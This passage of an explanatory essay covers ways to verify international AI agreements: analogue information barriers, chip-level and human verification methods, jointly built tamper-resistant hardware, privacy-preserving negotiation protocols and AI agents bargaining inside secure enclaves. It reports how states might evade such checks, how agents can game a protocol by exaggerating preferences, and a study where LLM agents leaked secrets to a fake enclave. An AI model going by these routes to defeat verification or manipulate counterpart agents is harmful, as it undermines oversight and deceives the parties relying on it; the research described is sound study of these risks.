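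In May 2026 *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* reported a test of an information barrier made from analogue electronics. The barrier correctly rejected a depleted-uranium fake when comparing it with highly enriched uranium. The researchers had no plutonium to test. They chose analogue parts because inspectors can't yet examine every component of a modern digital chip for hidden functions. This limitation makes it harder to put a similar barrier around an AI data centre, which consists mostly of such chips.

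### What researchers have built for AI

An equivalent barrier for AI research would let a program read a laboratory's private records and report only whether the laboratory's speed-up factor had reached 3. This would work only if the laboratory couldn't falsify those records.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check what large groups of AI chips are doing. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. These human methods are the closest to ready. Many of the technical ones didn't exist yet or hadn't been seriously tested against attack, and Baker and colleagues expected determined states to get around them until research had advanced.

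Even if all six worked, they would show only which models, data and code a laboratory had used. Somebody would still have to estimate a speed-up factor from that information, and METR's wide range for Anthropic suggests that this is harder than hiding the inputs.

Two rival blocs could share the work of building the equipment. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of a series of reports on hardware for governing AI chips, suggests that each bloc supply its own security processor for the same device. The device would lock if the processors gave different answers, so a hidden flaw in one processor wouldn't be enough to defeat the device. Each bloc could also build one of two nested protective cases. Inspectors would test perhaps one finished device in a thousand, which would give them a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device if a factory produced 1,000 of them.

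Private negotiation is further along, at least on a small scale. In *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi, 2025), software agents chose a package of issues under a shared limit. The protocol hid each agent's preferences by splitting them into random pieces that were meaningless on their own. An earlier protocol also hid the preferences but showed each candidate agreement, so an observer could infer what the agents wanted from the sequence. The new one revealed only the final agreement. It took just under three hours on a laptop for 17 agents.

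The protocol searches for the package with the highest total value to all the agents, based on the preferences they enter. An agent can therefore shift the result in its favor by exaggerating how much it cares about an issue. The experiment measured how long the calculation took as the number of agents increased, and it gives no reason to think that governments would enter honest numbers.

States could also send AI agents to negotiate inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that outsiders can't read. The enclave would release any deal the agents reached, or delete everything they said if they failed to reach one. This could allow much franker bargaining than talks between human delegates, who can't forget a rival's secrets if the talks collapse.

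The agents have to recognise when they can speak freely. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, found that ten AI models were bad at this. Each model was selling an invention and had to decide how much to tell a buyer. A judge scored the disclosures from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the model's instructions indicated no secure enclave, 0.45 when they indicated one, and 0.47 when a security check also confirmed it. When the check failed, the average fell to 0.09.

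All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but three also disclosed less after a successful one. Many models accepted an unsupported claim of security, which a rival could exploit by inviting B's agent into a fake enclave. The experiment used a simulated enclave, and newer models may assess the evidence better.

Even a genuine enclave keeps the agents' conversation private only if they fail to agree or their agreement reveals little. If they settle on 4.5 by taking the midpoint of the overlap between their ranges, A can still calculate B's minimum from that number.
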